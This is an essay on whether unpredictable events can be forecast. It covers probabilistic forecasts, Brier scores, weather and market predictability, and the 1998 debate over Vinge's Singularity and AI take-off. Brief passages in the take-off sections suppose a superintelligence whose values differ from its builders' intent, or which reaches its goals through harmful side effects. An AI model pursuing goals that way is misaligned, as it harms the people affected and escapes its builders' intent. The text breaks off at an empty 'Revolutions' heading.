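# Are hard-to-predict events simply hard to predict? Unpredictability and the value of forecasting distant technological change

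## What it means to say an event is hard to predict

People say some version of "hard-to-predict events are hard to predict" about wars, market crashes and new technologies, and many conclude that there is no point in forecasting such events because nobody can tell when they will come or what they will be like. Forecasting means stating in advance how likely various outcomes are. Meteorologists, economists and ecologists all do it, with very uneven success. The encyclopedia entry *What Can Be Forecast?* contrasts the time of tomorrow's sunrise, which forecasters can give very precisely, with currency exchange rates, which are very difficult to forecast accurately. It attributes the difference to how well we understand the factors at work and how much unexplained variability remains.

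Taken literally, the opening sentence can't be false, so it probably can't support a substantive conclusion. But people who say it may mean something more. Suppose a woman at a bus stop tells a stranger that the number 12 is unpredictable. If she has never looked at the timetable, she has told him only about herself, and he can go and read it. But she may know that the route crosses a railway line, that freight trains hold the bus there for up to twenty minutes, and that the railway doesn't publish when they run. In that case he has learned something about the bus. He can check whether the late buses coincide with the trains, and he can act on what she said by leaving earlier or taking the tram.

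We can call her remark a *restatement* if it conveys only that we cannot now forecast the event well, and a *finding* if it adds a cause, a measured limit or a testable consequence. Even with the finding about the freight trains, the stranger can forecast that the bus will very probably arrive within twenty minutes of its scheduled time.

### Forecasts as probabilities

If "predicting" means naming the one thing that will happen, hardly anything of interest is predictable. A *probabilistic forecast* instead gives each possible outcome a probability, and it is informative whenever those probabilities are unequal. A forecast that gives one candidate a 70% chance of winning and the other 30% doesn't name the winner, but it would help someone decide how to bet.

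In *Re: The Singularity*, the economist Robin Hanson replied to a mailing-list correspondent who had written that a posthuman being whose actions he could predict would be no different from a wind-up toy. Hanson answered that there is "a vast region of predictability" between the toy and the incomprehensible. Meteorologists have practical reasons to agree. In *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, Brown quotes the forecasting researcher Allan Murphy as saying that ignoring uncertainty generally reduces a forecast's quality and value more than anything else could.

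"Unequal" needs a qualification. In a town where it rains on three days out of ten, a 30% chance of rain is an unequal forecast (30 against 70) and is better than no forecast, but anyone with the town's records could have produced it. *The ecological forecast limit revisited* (2024) uses a stricter test, borrowed from climate research, under which a variable is predictable for as long as the forecast distribution differs from the long-run one. So a forecast can be informative compared with total ignorance but add nothing to the historical record. Whether people call an event "unpredictable" depends heavily on which comparison they have in mind, and they seldom state it.

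### Base rate, calibration and horizon

The figure from the archive is the *base rate*: how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. Robert de Neufville, who forecasts professionally for the prediction site Metaculus, counts wars, famines and pandemics as relatively predictable for this reason. They are terrible, but they recur, so we can say roughly how often. An event without precedent has no base rate of its own. A forecaster can then trace a plausible chain of events forward, or borrow a rate from the event's nearest relatives. A nuclear war would differ from a conventional war in important ways, de Neufville argues, but the two would probably escalate similarly. He grants that the comparison gets weaker as the likeness does, and still prefers a weak comparison to none. (The borrowed number is then only as good as the choice of relatives, and two sensible people may choose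 differently.)

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If it rains on about 30% of the days to which a forecaster gave a 30% chance, she is well calibrated at that level. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau published the record of 85 rain forecasts that were poorly calibrated. When the stated chance was below 20%, it rained 7% of the time. When the stated chance was between 40% and 59%, it rained 29% of the time, and at 80% or above it rained only half the time. The forecasts were overconfident, but it rained more often when the stated chance was higher. They therefore contained real information on a distorted scale, and Brier advised adjusting the scale.

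A forecaster can also have the opposite fault. In the town where it rains three days in ten, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is extremely well calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which day to hold the picnic.

The *forecast horizon* is the time between making a forecast and the date it is about. Accuracy usually falls as the horizon lengthens. For example, it is easier to predict how a person will vote at the next election than three elections from now (Yan and Rahal, 2024, *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*). Together with the ecologists' test, this helps explain what "too far ahead" means. As the horizon grows, the best available forecast moves towards the base rate, and past some point the two are the same. A forecaster can still make a forecast beyond that point, but it adds nothing to what the historical record already shows.

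### Scoring a forecast

Counting correct calls is not a reliable way to tell a good probabilistic forecast from a bad one, as the US Army Signal Corps found out early. In an account of how the checking of forecasts began, Murphy describes the tornado forecasts that a Sergeant Finley published in 1884, more than 95% of which were correct. Tornadoes are so rare that always forecasting "no tornado" would also have produced a very high percentage of correct forecasts.

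Brier's paper offered a better measure, and it now carries his name. Write $p$ for the probability that a forecaster gave to a yes/no event, and $o$ for the outcome: 1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't. The *Brier score* of that forecast is

$$(p-o)^2$$

and the score of a series of forecasts is the average, as University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains. Lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0 and complete certainty in the wrong direction scores 1. (Brier's own formula adds the squared gaps for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so for a yes/no event it gives exactly twice these numbers.)

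Now take an event with a base rate of 10%, and a forecaster who says 10% every time. On one occasion in ten the event happens and she pays $0.9^2 = 0.81$. On the other nine she pays $0.1^2 = 0.01$. Her average is $0.081 + 0.009 = 0.09$. A colleague who always says 50% pays 0.25 on every occasion, whatever happens. In general, for base rate $b$ and a constant forecast $p$, the average score is

$$b(1-p)^2 + (1-b)p^2 = b(1-b) + (p-b)^2$$

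The term $b(1-b)$ is there whatever she says. The term $(p-b)^2$ is the price of saying something other than the base rate.

| Probability stated every time | Average score, base rate 10% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.73 |

So a forecaster can score fairly well by admitting ignorance. One who cannot tell one occasion from another, and gives the base rate of 10% each time, scores better than one who always says 50%, and saying 50% scores much better than being confident in the wrong answer. Brier advised his colleagues that a forecaster with no skill should state the base rate. He added that a forecaster is "fooling nobody but himself" if he gives only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them.

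*Skill* is how much more accurate a forecast is than a simple baseline such as the base rate. It is often expressed as one minus the forecaster's score divided by the baseline's score. The woman who always says 10% has zero skill. Suppose a third forecaster can partly tell when the event is more likely. She says 40% on a fifth of the occasions and 2.5% on the rest, and she is perfectly calibrated at both levels. Her average score is 0.0675, against 0.09 for the base rate, which is a skill of 25%. But she never says that the event will *probably* happen, so a listener who wanted it named in advance would complain that she missed every occurrence.

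The forecaster does better in Brier's own worked example. It rained on three of ten occasions, and the actual forecasts scored 0.19 on his doubled scale, whereas saying 30% every time would have scored 0.42. That is a skill of about 55%, but ten occasions are too few to rely on. A slightly wrong base rate would have made little difference, since saying 20% every time would have scored 0.44.

The Brier score barely distinguishes good from bad forecasts of rare disasters. If the base rate is 1%, a forecaster who always says 1% averages 0.0099, and one who always says "never" averages 0.0100. It would take an enormous number of forecasts to tell the two forecasters apart by score, but a decision about insurance might depend on whether the risk is 1% or zero.

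A single outcome is also weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy. If she gives an event a 10% chance and it happens, she gets a poor Brier score of 0.81, but her forecast may still have been exactly right. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, treat it as well understood that isolated predictions are not a reliable guide to accuracy, especially when someone selects them after the event. So for a one-off event, most of the evidence about a forecaster has to come from her record on other questions.

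### Intrinsic and practical limits

Forecasts can fail for two reasons. An *intrinsic limit* is a bound on forecasting that remains even as data and models improve. A *practical limit* comes from today's data, models or effort, and improving these could move it. Martin and colleagues contrast a die roll with the return of a comet. Even a perfect forecaster can only give the odds for the die, while someone who fails to predict the comet's return needs better observations or calculations.

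A record of failed predictions looks the same whether events are unpredictable in principle or only in practice. The researchers tried to predict how widely posts would spread on Twitter. Even with unusually rich data, including the past performance of identical content, their best model explained less than half of the variation. They took this as a sign that even unlimited data would leave predictions well short of certainty. They then simulated the spread of posts on an artificial network and found that they could predict much better there, but only when the system was uniform and they knew it perfectly in advance. Small errors in estimating a post's quality substantially lowered the best achievable accuracy. This is good evidence that the limit on accuracy is low in practice. But because that limit rises as people measure quality better, it is at least partly a practical one, though perhaps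 hard to overcome.

Yan and Rahal argue that any claim that something is unpredictable holds only relative to some body of information, and that we can never know whether better measurement or better models would reduce the error further. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines an outcome's unpredictability as the expected error, at a given horizon, of the best predictor available with a given amount of data and computing, so more of either may lower it. Forecast accuracy measures only the predictability that a particular model has achieved, as *Predictability Measures for Power Quality Time Series in Medium-Term Forecasting* (2026) explains for electricity networks.

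Yan and Rahal are right that a record of failed predictions can't by itself establish an intrinsic limit, but their conclusion is a little too strong if it is taken to rule out such limits altogether. The mechanism of a die roll, for example, can give us good reason to think that more data won't help us predict it. The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 shows why failure alone is weak evidence of a limit. According to de Neufville, the bomb exploded with 2.5 times the expected yield because its designers had assumed that only one isotope of lithium would contribute, and a second one did too. The result was a complete surprise to them, but only because they were missing a fact about lithium.

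### Take-off

The standard example in arguments about unpredictable technology is *take-off*, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. People call a take-off "sudden" or "hard" when it takes days to months. Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, describes a mechanism the novelist Vernor Vinge proposed in 1993, in which computers of human intelligence rapidly and repeatedly increase their own intelligence. Others expect a "soft" take-off, a continuous ramping up of investment and capability, and the researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the two views in 2021 (*MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*). Take-off became the standard example because it combines several difficulties. It has no precedent and so no base rate of its own, and a fast one would give little warning, as Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky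 Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out, leaving little time to correct a bad forecast. Vinge also said that the future beyond it is unknowable.

When someone says that a take-off, or any other event, is too unpredictable to forecast, the first step is to find out which part is unpredictable: whether the event happens, when, how fast, or what follows. The next is to test whether the claim about that part is a finding or a restatement, and then to check how far ahead comparable forecasts have kept any skill. The forecast can then be written down, with a range as wide as the evidence requires. It is possible to work out what the forecast is worth to a particular decision, and to act on it, only after these steps.

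## Finding out which part of the event is unpredictable

Whether an event happens, when, how fast, and what follows are separate questions, and someone who can't answer one may be able to answer the others quite well.

In a country with fixed parliamentary terms, everyone knows when the next election will be, and the law sets how quickly the new government takes over. Only the result and its consequences are uncertain. By contrast, nobody can tell a family whether or when their house will burn, but firefighters know how fast a fire spreads and what it leaves behind. That is enough to tell the family where to put smoke alarms, whereas a family told only that fires are unpredictable might not buy any.

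We can also know the possible outcomes of an event without being able to predict which will occur. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell wrote of a watershed where an imperceptible deviation decides which of two valleys we go down into. In a passage that Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes, he said that prediction there "becomes impossible". But a walker on the ridge can see that there are only two valleys and prepare for both.

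A forecaster can give each question its own probability. Suppose she thinks there is a 40% chance of a take-off within thirty years and, if there is one, a 25% chance that it will be sudden. (The numbers are only illustrative.) Then she gives a sudden take-off within thirty years a chance of

$$0.40 \times 0.25 = 0.10$$

If she has no idea what the world would be like after the event, the 10% doesn't change, and it may be enough for some decisions. She can also answer "whether" and "when" together by giving the probability that the event will have happened by each future date. If those probabilities level off at 70% however far ahead she looks, she is giving a 30% chance that it never happens.

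The answers affect one another. *The Singularity Overview and Framework* (2012), which divides the subject into three theses, warns that such divisions can hide important connections. For example, a sudden take-off would leave competitors little time to catch up, so it probably makes a world with one dominant power more likely. She should therefore estimate what follows a sudden take-off separately from what follows a slow one.

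### What Vinge claimed in 1993

The best-known claim that we can't see past a technological change comes from *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, an essay that Vinge presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. His subject was a little broader than take-off, because by "the Singularity" he meant the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, whether through AI, computer networks, closer links between people and computers, or biology. People remember his claim about what comes afterwards, but Vinge (1993) took a position on all four questions, with very different degrees of confidence.

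He was unsure whether the Singularity would happen. If single neurons do far more computing than most researchers believed, the computers of 1992 might have been ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain, and hardware might stop improving before it closed the gap. But he thought that if the Singularity could happen, it would, because the economic and military advantages of automation were so great that outlawing it would only ensure that someone else got there first.

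Vinge said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific years because an acquaintance, Charles Platt, had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising such things within thirty years. This is an ordinary forecast with a range, based on the steady improvement of computer hardware. Vinge was much less hopeful about predicting the exact moment, and thought the event that set things off might surprise even the researchers involved.

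He expected the change to be faster than any earlier technical revolution. He argued that humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does because they can try things out in their heads. Machines that ran such simulations even faster would outpace us in the same way. He admitted that he had only analogies for what might happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" later.

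Vinge's famous phrase "an opaque wall across the future" concerns the aftermath. He used it to describe what writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology might do, increasingly felt. They had once been able to set their wildest stories millions of years ahead, but now even their most careful extrapolations led to something unknowable in the near future.

This is rather weak evidence about the future, because it is a report that novelists were stuck. A novelist needs particular characters doing particular things, so she can't build a plot from a broad probability, but a government might find one very useful. Vinge also saw some way past the wall. In the same essay, he expected a world of extremely fast communication between minds, in which pieces of a self could be copied and merged, and he listed human extinction among the possibilities.

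### The 1998 exchange

Hanson thought that conversations about the Singularity ranged so widely that people rarely examined any one part of it. To remedy this, he invited 34 people to write comments on Vinge's idea, as he describes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, Vinge answered each of them by name, and an open discussion followed on the Extropians mailing list from 6 to 20 September 1998. A later anthology included the comments of eight of the thirteen under the title *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013).

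The philosopher Nick Bostrom began by separating three meanings of "singularity". "Verticality" is a moment when technology develops extremely fast. "Superintelligence" is the creation of minds beyond the human level. "Unpredictability" is a point past which we can foresee almost nothing. These correspond roughly to the questions of how fast technology develops, whether superintelligence arrives, and what happens afterwards. Bostrom had no separate name for the question of when. Vinge seemed to believe in all three, but Bostrom saw that we could get the first two without the third. He regretted that people had made Unpredictability part of the definition, because it tended "to create a mental block".

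Bostrom also noticed that Unpredictability is an extreme claim. It means that we cannot have knowledge of the world after the Singularity, not just that we lack it. He pointed out that if we believed this, we would have no reason to try to make the Singularity go well, because we could not anticipate the effects of anything we did now.

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, quotes the predictions that Bostrom thought we could still make. A superintelligence would probably spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent agents competed, we could use economic reasoning to predict some of their behaviour. And since people would create the first superintelligence, its values would probably be theirs, so we could list the values that influential people are likely to hold and ask what world each would lead to. This last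 prediction depends on the large assumption that the builders succeed in giving the machine the values they intend. Bostrom granted that a serious mistake could prevent this. Unless we are confident that they will avoid such a mistake, we can't predict the outcome from their values.

Hanson disputed Vinge's comparison of humans facing posthumans to goldfish facing humans, the analogy that makes the wall seem plausible. He argued that goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they can't think abstractly, whereas people can, and already have several sciences of the mind. Groups of people also understand things that no single member does. He therefore saw no sharp horizon, and expected our view of the future to fade into "a fog of possibilities, as usual".

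Hal Finney showed that even if we accept the analogy, we should not conclude that we can predict nothing. In the posts that Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) exchanged on the mailing list, he observed that insects cope reasonably well with humans. Butterflies avoid large animals, including us, and lice and cockroaches thrive in our company. They foresee very little of what we do, but they are fairly good at foreseeing the few things they need to. This is a good reply to the claim that nothing is predictable, but it isn't very reassuring, because thousands of years of living on human heads would not have prepared lice for medicated shampoo.

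The physicist Michael Nielsen took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable", and he counted any assignment of unequal probabilities as a prediction. The claim that we could make no useful predictions about a world dominated by AI seemed ridiculous to him by this standard.

His standard is easy to meet, and it is hard to see how anyone could fail it without contradiction. Suppose someone who claims total ignorance lists two futures, "humanity survives" and "humanity dies out". If she treats them as equally likely, she gives survival a 50% chance. If she then divides survival into "still in charge" and "no longer in charge" and treats all three futures as equally likely, she gives it 67%. The odds depend on which list she uses, and she can't choose between the lists by refusing to predict.

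Nielsen also proposed looking for futures that we can exclude. Special relativity implies that anyone who could send signals faster than light could send messages into the past, so we have good reason to think that even a superintelligence could not send such signals. In 1982 physicists used facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s to prove that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, so we may be able to learn more about the limits of future technology without any new physics. Computer scientists have found similar limits. In one of Nielsen's examples, no ordinary computer can, in general, efficiently work out the output of an enormous circuit from a compressed description of it.

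Vinge had once suggested that after the Singularity, any goal would be attainable if humans could state it and measure success objectively. These exclusions led him to agree that Nielsen had found clear goals that are unattainable. But Nielsen admitted that physical limits are arguably not the interesting ones. He was unsure how much we could say about future social, political and economic institutions, which are hard to forecast even in our present society.

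### What Vinge gave up

Some of the frustration in the exchange came from how people used the claim. Broderick and Hanson both cited a complaint by Anders Sandberg, whose own comment was about how technology spreads. Sandberg had complained that many discussions simply end with the remark that we cannot predict anything after the Singularity, and he compared this to religious believers ending an inquiry by calling something the will of God. Hanson asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who told others not to think about the subject.

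In his replies, Vinge noted that his claim of unknowability had drawn more criticism than any of his others, and said he had no "killer argument" for it. He now wished to defend only the claim that superhuman intelligence would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He still considered this mild version very credible. His intuition still favoured the strong version, but he had come to find views like Hanson's more plausible. He suggested that the part of a superhuman mind that makes decisions might be no deeper than a person, with extraordinarily good intuition beneath it. He also answered Hanson's request, in a way, by writing that speculating about superhumans is "a matter of life and death" if the take-off is soft.

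We should stop forecasting if things are unknowable, but if they are only less understandable than before, we should forecast with wider ranges.

The mild version is hard to dispute, and Hanson soon stopped disputing it. In *Singularity* (Hanson, 1998), he turned to timing. He wrote that most people would accept that our descendants might become very strange to us over a billion years, and that Vinge was suggesting it could happen within a few years. Vinge seemed to argue that progress speeds up with processor speed. Hanson objected that progress had accelerated enormously over the hundred thousand years up to about a century ago, while brains ran at the same speed. It hadn't accelerated much since then, even though processors had become much faster. Finney answered that computers might have to pass some threshold before they made a difference. The philosopher Max More also doubted the speed,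 and expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", because a superintelligence would have to work with slower people and organisations and wait for the results of experiments. Researchers have since modelled the question more formally, and Sandberg's (2009) review of such models found that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth.

On 16 September, Vinge (1998) set out three cases for planning purposes in *Singularity*: no Singularity, a hard take-off and a soft one. He then ranked particular scenarios by likelihood. He thought the most likely was a very hard take-off arising from large numbers of small networked computers, followed by no Singularity because people never learn to manage the complexity of very large software systems. He had also said what to watch for. If programmers kept building their most powerful systems by conventional, deterministic engineering, he would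 bet against the Singularity, and if they turned to methods more like biology, he would expect it. Neural networks, which developers train on data instead of writing out the rules, fit the second description better. So although Vinge wrote of the opaque wall, he also made forecasts about whether the Singularity would happen that people could check.

Hanson gave up the same day ("O.K. Uncle"). He concluded that by "singularity" Vinge meant only that big changes will come when we get superhumans, and that Vinge's dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast were not part of the concept. Hanson was disappointed, but he had learned that the single claim people had argued about for years combined a modest claim about the aftermath with two bold ones, about date and speed, that needed their own arguments.

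### Markets and the weather

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist who was on Hanson's list of invitees but didn't comment, later made a simpler objection on his blog. He wrote that if a singularity is a point past which we cannot predict, then the stock market is an "ongoing, rolling singularity", and so are most aspects of the weather. He asked what was supposed to be new about an unpredictable future.

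One reader replied that we can predict a good deal about both share prices and the climate. Shares tend to rise over the long run and occasionally move sharply, and climate scientists' estimates of warming differ by only a few degrees. Another reader thought the Singularity would be a bigger change than a crash, because after a crash we still know roughly what the world will be like. Szabo doubted that we know even that much, and said that few people in the 1440s could have imagined a society in which most people could read.

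I think the replies make Szabo's objection more useful. Someone who says the world after take-off is unpredictable may mean it is unpredictable in the way markets are. That claim isn't new, and people already manage such uncertainty in markets with ranges, averages and insurance. Or he may mean that even the regularities we rely on in markets and weather will be missing. That would be new, but he would need a better reason to expect it than the fact that the future has often surprised us.

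### Predicting a smarter mind

The "event horizon thesis" is the view that the results of superintelligence will be unpredictable in a way that those of other technologies are not (steven0461, 2012). The argument for it is that if you could always predict what a superintelligence would do, you would be a superintelligence yourself, and you aren't.

Yampolskiy offers a proof by contradiction that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a machine smarter than any human, even if they know its final goals. He reasons that a person who could accurately predict the machine's decisions could make the same decisions herself. She would then be as smart as the machine, which contradicts its definition as smarter than any human.

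Yampolskiy assumes that her prediction $p(s)$ matches the machine's action $a(s)$ in every situation $s$, and derives a contradiction. If the derivation works, it shows that she is wrong in at least one situation, but not that she is wrong in most. A beginner watching a grandmaster can predict the move when only one is legal, and often when there is an obvious recapture. The derivation also assumes that she makes her predictions in her own head. If she has a copy of the machine and runs it first, she can predict its decisions without being any smarter.

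The more important reply is that she may not need to predict the actions. The developers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did not know which moves it would make. They did know that it would try to win. In chess we can even put a number on this kind of expectation. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated $d$ points above her opponent should score on average

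$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. For a gap of 400 points this is about 0.91, and for 800 points about 0.99. As the gap grows, a spectator becomes worse at guessing the stronger player's moves and more confident about who will win. Yampolskiy quotes writers who call this state "Vingean uncertainty". He accepts it himself, and says that better-than-random statistical prediction remains possible.

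So the argument doesn't show that the future is completely unpredictable. As steven0461 says, if we know what a much more capable agent wants, we can predict that it will probably get it, without knowing how. But much about the future would still be uncertain.

We know what a chess player wants from the rules of the game, but we may not know what a superintelligence wants, and then we can't use its goals to predict the outcome. We can still make some predictions. If we found an alien machine that was efficiently gathering and distributing energy, we could guess that someone had designed it for a purpose, even if we didn't know the purpose, because energy is useful for almost any goal. But we would learn very little about how the aliens would treat us.

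In the real world, unlike in chess, it matters very much how a machine achieves its goal. Yampolskiy observes that there are infinitely many paths to any desirable state of the world, most of which have bad side effects. Someone may correctly predict that a machine will end a disease without knowing what it will do to patients in the process.

The rules of chess are also fixed, and both players know them all. But in the real world, a superintelligence might know facts that we don't, and might use them in ways we wouldn't recognise as promising even if we saw them in advance. We understand chemistry well enough to be fairly confident that it won't turn lead into gold by ordinary chemical means, but we understand human psychology much less well and shouldn't be confident about what is possible there. If two superintelligences of similar strength have opposed goals, we can only guess which will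 prevail, as in a chess game between equal players.

We can use the chess example to predict what a smarter mind will achieve once it exists, but not whether or when anyone will build one, or how quickly it will surpass us.

### The four questions for a take-off

The table groups the claims from the debate by the question each one answers. Only the last row includes a claim that the answer is unknowable.

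| Question | What people claimed | What they called unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Will it happen? | Vinge in 1993: perhaps not, but it will if it can. Vinge in 1998: "no Singularity" is the second most likely scenario. Nielsen: the rise of a dominant AI is highly questionable. | Nothing. They were unsure, and gave reasons. |
| When? | Vinge: between 2005 and 2030. Yudkowsky, in 1998: the same range. Hanson: superhuman AI may well come eventually, but few people would endorse Vinge's dates. | The exact moment, which Vinge thought might surprise even the researchers. |
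| How fast? | Vinge: faster than any earlier technical revolution. More: a surge, with large gains perhaps taking years or decades. Hanson: faster processors have not brought much faster progress so far. Sandberg: small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth. | Nothing. They disagreed about the speed. |
| What is the world like afterwards? | Vinge in 1998: progress is "qualitatively less understandable". Bostrom: some features are predictable with reasonable confidence. Nielsen: physics and computer science exclude some futures. steven0461: a superintelligence probably achieves its goals. | In 1993, nearly everything (Vinge). The machine's specific actions (Yampolskiy). Perhaps institutions and politics (Nielsen). |

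## Testing whether unpredictability is a finding or a restatement

Once someone has said which part of an event is unpredictable, we can ask whether she knows something about that part or has merely failed to forecast it so far. Four questions help to tell the difference:

1. Does the claim name a cause of the unpredictability, other than our past failures?
2. Does it say how far ahead, or about which features, prediction fails?
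3. Does it say which new data would help and which would not?
4. Could any observation show it to be false?

If the answer to all four questions is no, the claim is a restatement. The woman at the bus stop who blames the freight trains can answer yes to all four. She names a cause and says the delays last at most twenty minutes. The railway's schedule would help her, but rereading the bus timetable would not. Her claim is wrong if the late buses don't coincide with the trains.

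*Don't Feel Bad If You Can't Predict the Future*, a Communications of the ACM column from about 2012 for computing professionals who have to make forecasts, attributes unpredictability to the fact that outcomes "depend on unpredictable events and human declarations". The part about unpredictable events fails all four questions because it explains unpredictability by more unpredictability. The part about declarations, meaning commitments such as a decision to adopt a technology, is a little better because it names a cause. But plenty of declarations are easy to foresee, since parliaments publish their timetables and companies announce products months ahead. The columnist would still need to say which declarations are hard to foresee, and why.

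The question people skip most often is which features of the future are unpredictable, and how far ahead. Tyler points out in *The Singularity is Nonsense* that some things are unpredictable over a few seconds and others are highly predictable over billions of years, so prediction doesn't break down at one date for everything. A claim that "the future" is unpredictable, without a stated time horizon or subject, is therefore false for some things.

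A claim can do well on all four questions and still be wrong. The test only shows whether there is anything to check.

### Weather

Meteorologists forecast the weather by measuring the present state of the atmosphere and calculating forward. Their measurements contain small errors, which grow over time. In 1966 Jule Charney and colleagues reported that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. At that rate, an initial error one-eighth the size that would make a forecast useless would reach that size in three doublings, or fifteen days. According to *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025), the famous two-week limit on weather forecasts comes from this study, although people usually credit it to the meteorologist Edward Lorenz.

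If that were the whole story, there would be no fixed limit. Halving the initial error would always buy another five days, so meteorologists could forecast as far ahead as they liked by building better instruments. In 1969 Lorenz described a worse problem. Small weather systems change faster than large ones, so errors in them grow faster too, and then spread to the larger systems. Suppose that an error takes 5 days to spread from the large systems to the whole map, 2.5 days to reach the large systems from those half their size, 1.25 days from those half as large again, and so on. (The numbers are only illustrative.) Then even if meteorologists measure ever smaller systems perfectly, the longest useful forecast is

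$$5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + \dots = 10 \text{ days}$$

Each improvement adds half as much forecasting time as the one before. Researchers call this the "real" butterfly effect to distinguish it from ordinary chaos, in which errors grow at the same rate however small they are.

Lorenz's claim does well on the test. It names a cause and a horizon, and implies that better instruments will help only up to a point. Anyone who regularly forecast the day-to-day weather much further ahead would show it to be wrong, and researchers have been probing the limit for decades. Vonich and Hakim list several estimates, which use different definitions of the limit and so aren't strictly comparable:

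| What researchers did | How long skill lasted |
|---|---|
| Extrapolated the error growth in Charney's study | About two weeks |
| Calculated the effect of cutting today's initial errors to a tenth | About 15 days in mid-latitudes |
| Compared nearly identical runs of detailed models | 17 days in mid-latitudes, over 20 in the tropics |
| Averaged many forecasts | Up to about 23 days |
| Chose the starting conditions with hindsight (Vonich and Hakim) | 27.5 days |

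For the last estimate, Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, a weather model trained on past weather instead of built to solve the equations of physics. They ran it from 732 starting times in 2020, compared each run with the actual weather, and repeatedly made slight adjustments to the starting conditions to reduce the error. The error at ten days fell by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starting times, they extended the adjustment over 32 days, and the runs stayed useful by the customary standard for 27.5 days.

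Vonich and Hakim had to know the weather to choose the starting conditions, so these were not forecasts. They say nobody yet knows how to find such conditions in real time. They argue that if some starting state lets a model follow the real atmosphere for a month, then the atmosphere's large-scale patterns must be at least that predictable.

The adjustments may have made up for GraphCast's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same adjusted starting conditions to a different learned model, Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast, so much of the gain was probably specific to GraphCast. But luck is not a plausible explanation for the gain, because they could adjust only about 1.6% as many numbers as they had to match.

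Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) give another reason for caution in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*. They trained weather models to run backwards, and one recovered past weather with skill for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for the same kind of model running forwards. This should be practically impossible, because friction and mixing smooth out differences in the air, and reversing them would make small errors grow explosively. They traced the result to the training data, which leave out the smallest and fastest motions. In a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, learned models that saw only the slow variables, at long intervals, forecast well and showed no butterfly effect, while models that saw everything forecast about seven times worse and showed something very like the butterfly effect.

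So the lack of a butterfly effect in a learned model is poor evidence that the atmosphere lacks one. But Hassanzadeh and colleagues also think these models have learned how small motions affect large ones without reproducing the rapid error growth of the small motions, and they call for revisiting the theory of predictability. The two-week limit looks less secure than it did, though nobody has yet beaten it by much in a real forecast.

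Even if the figure is right, it only rules out predicting whether it will rain in a particular town on a particular afternoon months from now. We can still predict that Chicago will be colder in January than in July, and slow changes in the oceans can help us forecast the coming season with some skill.

### Asset prices

A weather forecast doesn't change the weather, but a price forecast changes the price, because people trade on it.

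Suppose a tonne of wheat will be worth £100 at harvest if there is a drought and £60 if there isn't. Traders think the two are equally likely, so (ignoring interest and risk) they will pay £80 today for wheat delivered at harvest. Tomorrow meteorologists will publish an outlook that either raises the chance of drought to 70% or lowers it to 30%, and nobody knows which. The price will then be £88 or £72. These average £80, today's price, so a trader who knows only what the others know can't expect to profit by buying or selling now. If traders could already tell that the outlook would raise the chance of drought, they would bid the price up to £88 today, and it wouldn't change tomorrow.

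In general, let $F_t$ be today's price for wheat delivered at harvest, $S$ what the wheat will be worth then, and $I_t$ what traders know today. If the price is their best estimate, then

$$F_t = E[S \mid I_t]$$

Tomorrow's price will be the best estimate given tomorrow's information, which includes today's. Today's best guess about that future estimate is just today's estimate:

$$E[F_{t+1} \mid I_t] = F_t$$

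The economist Paul Samuelson published this argument in 1965 in *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly*, later reprinted in a handbook (Samuelson, 2015). He deduces that each price change is uncorrelated with earlier changes, and then allows for prices that rise by a constant average percentage.

Samuelson claimed only that price changes are "uncorrelated", not that they are "completely independent". In the wheat example, everyone can predict that the price will move by exactly £8 tomorrow, but nobody can predict the direction. His argument is therefore compatible with good forecasts of how much prices will move and how much an investor can expect to earn on average. It rules out using what everyone already knows to profit from the direction of the next change. More public data wouldn't make that possible, though someone with a secret copy of the outlook could do it.

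It is harder to say what would show the claim to be false. The economists Goldberg and Frydman point out that if "available information" means whatever traders use, the claim only describes markets. To turn it into a theory, economists had to say what the information is and how it gets into prices. We could then test the claim by looking for a trading rule that uses only public information and keeps making money after costs. Even finding one might not show the claim to be false, because the trader may simply be earning a reward for bearing a risk that others avoid. *Asset Prices in an Exchange Economy* (Lucas, 1978) models an economy in which everyone has correct expectations but dislikes risk, and prices there can be partly predictable.

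The physicist Stephen Wolfram, at Wolfram Science, finds it difficult to see how feedback could systematically remove every predictable element from prices, and he notes that many people believe they make money every day by predicting them. He has a point. Traders will presumably stop looking for patterns when the remaining ones are worth less than the cost of finding them, so we should expect some small patterns to survive.

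### Revolutions

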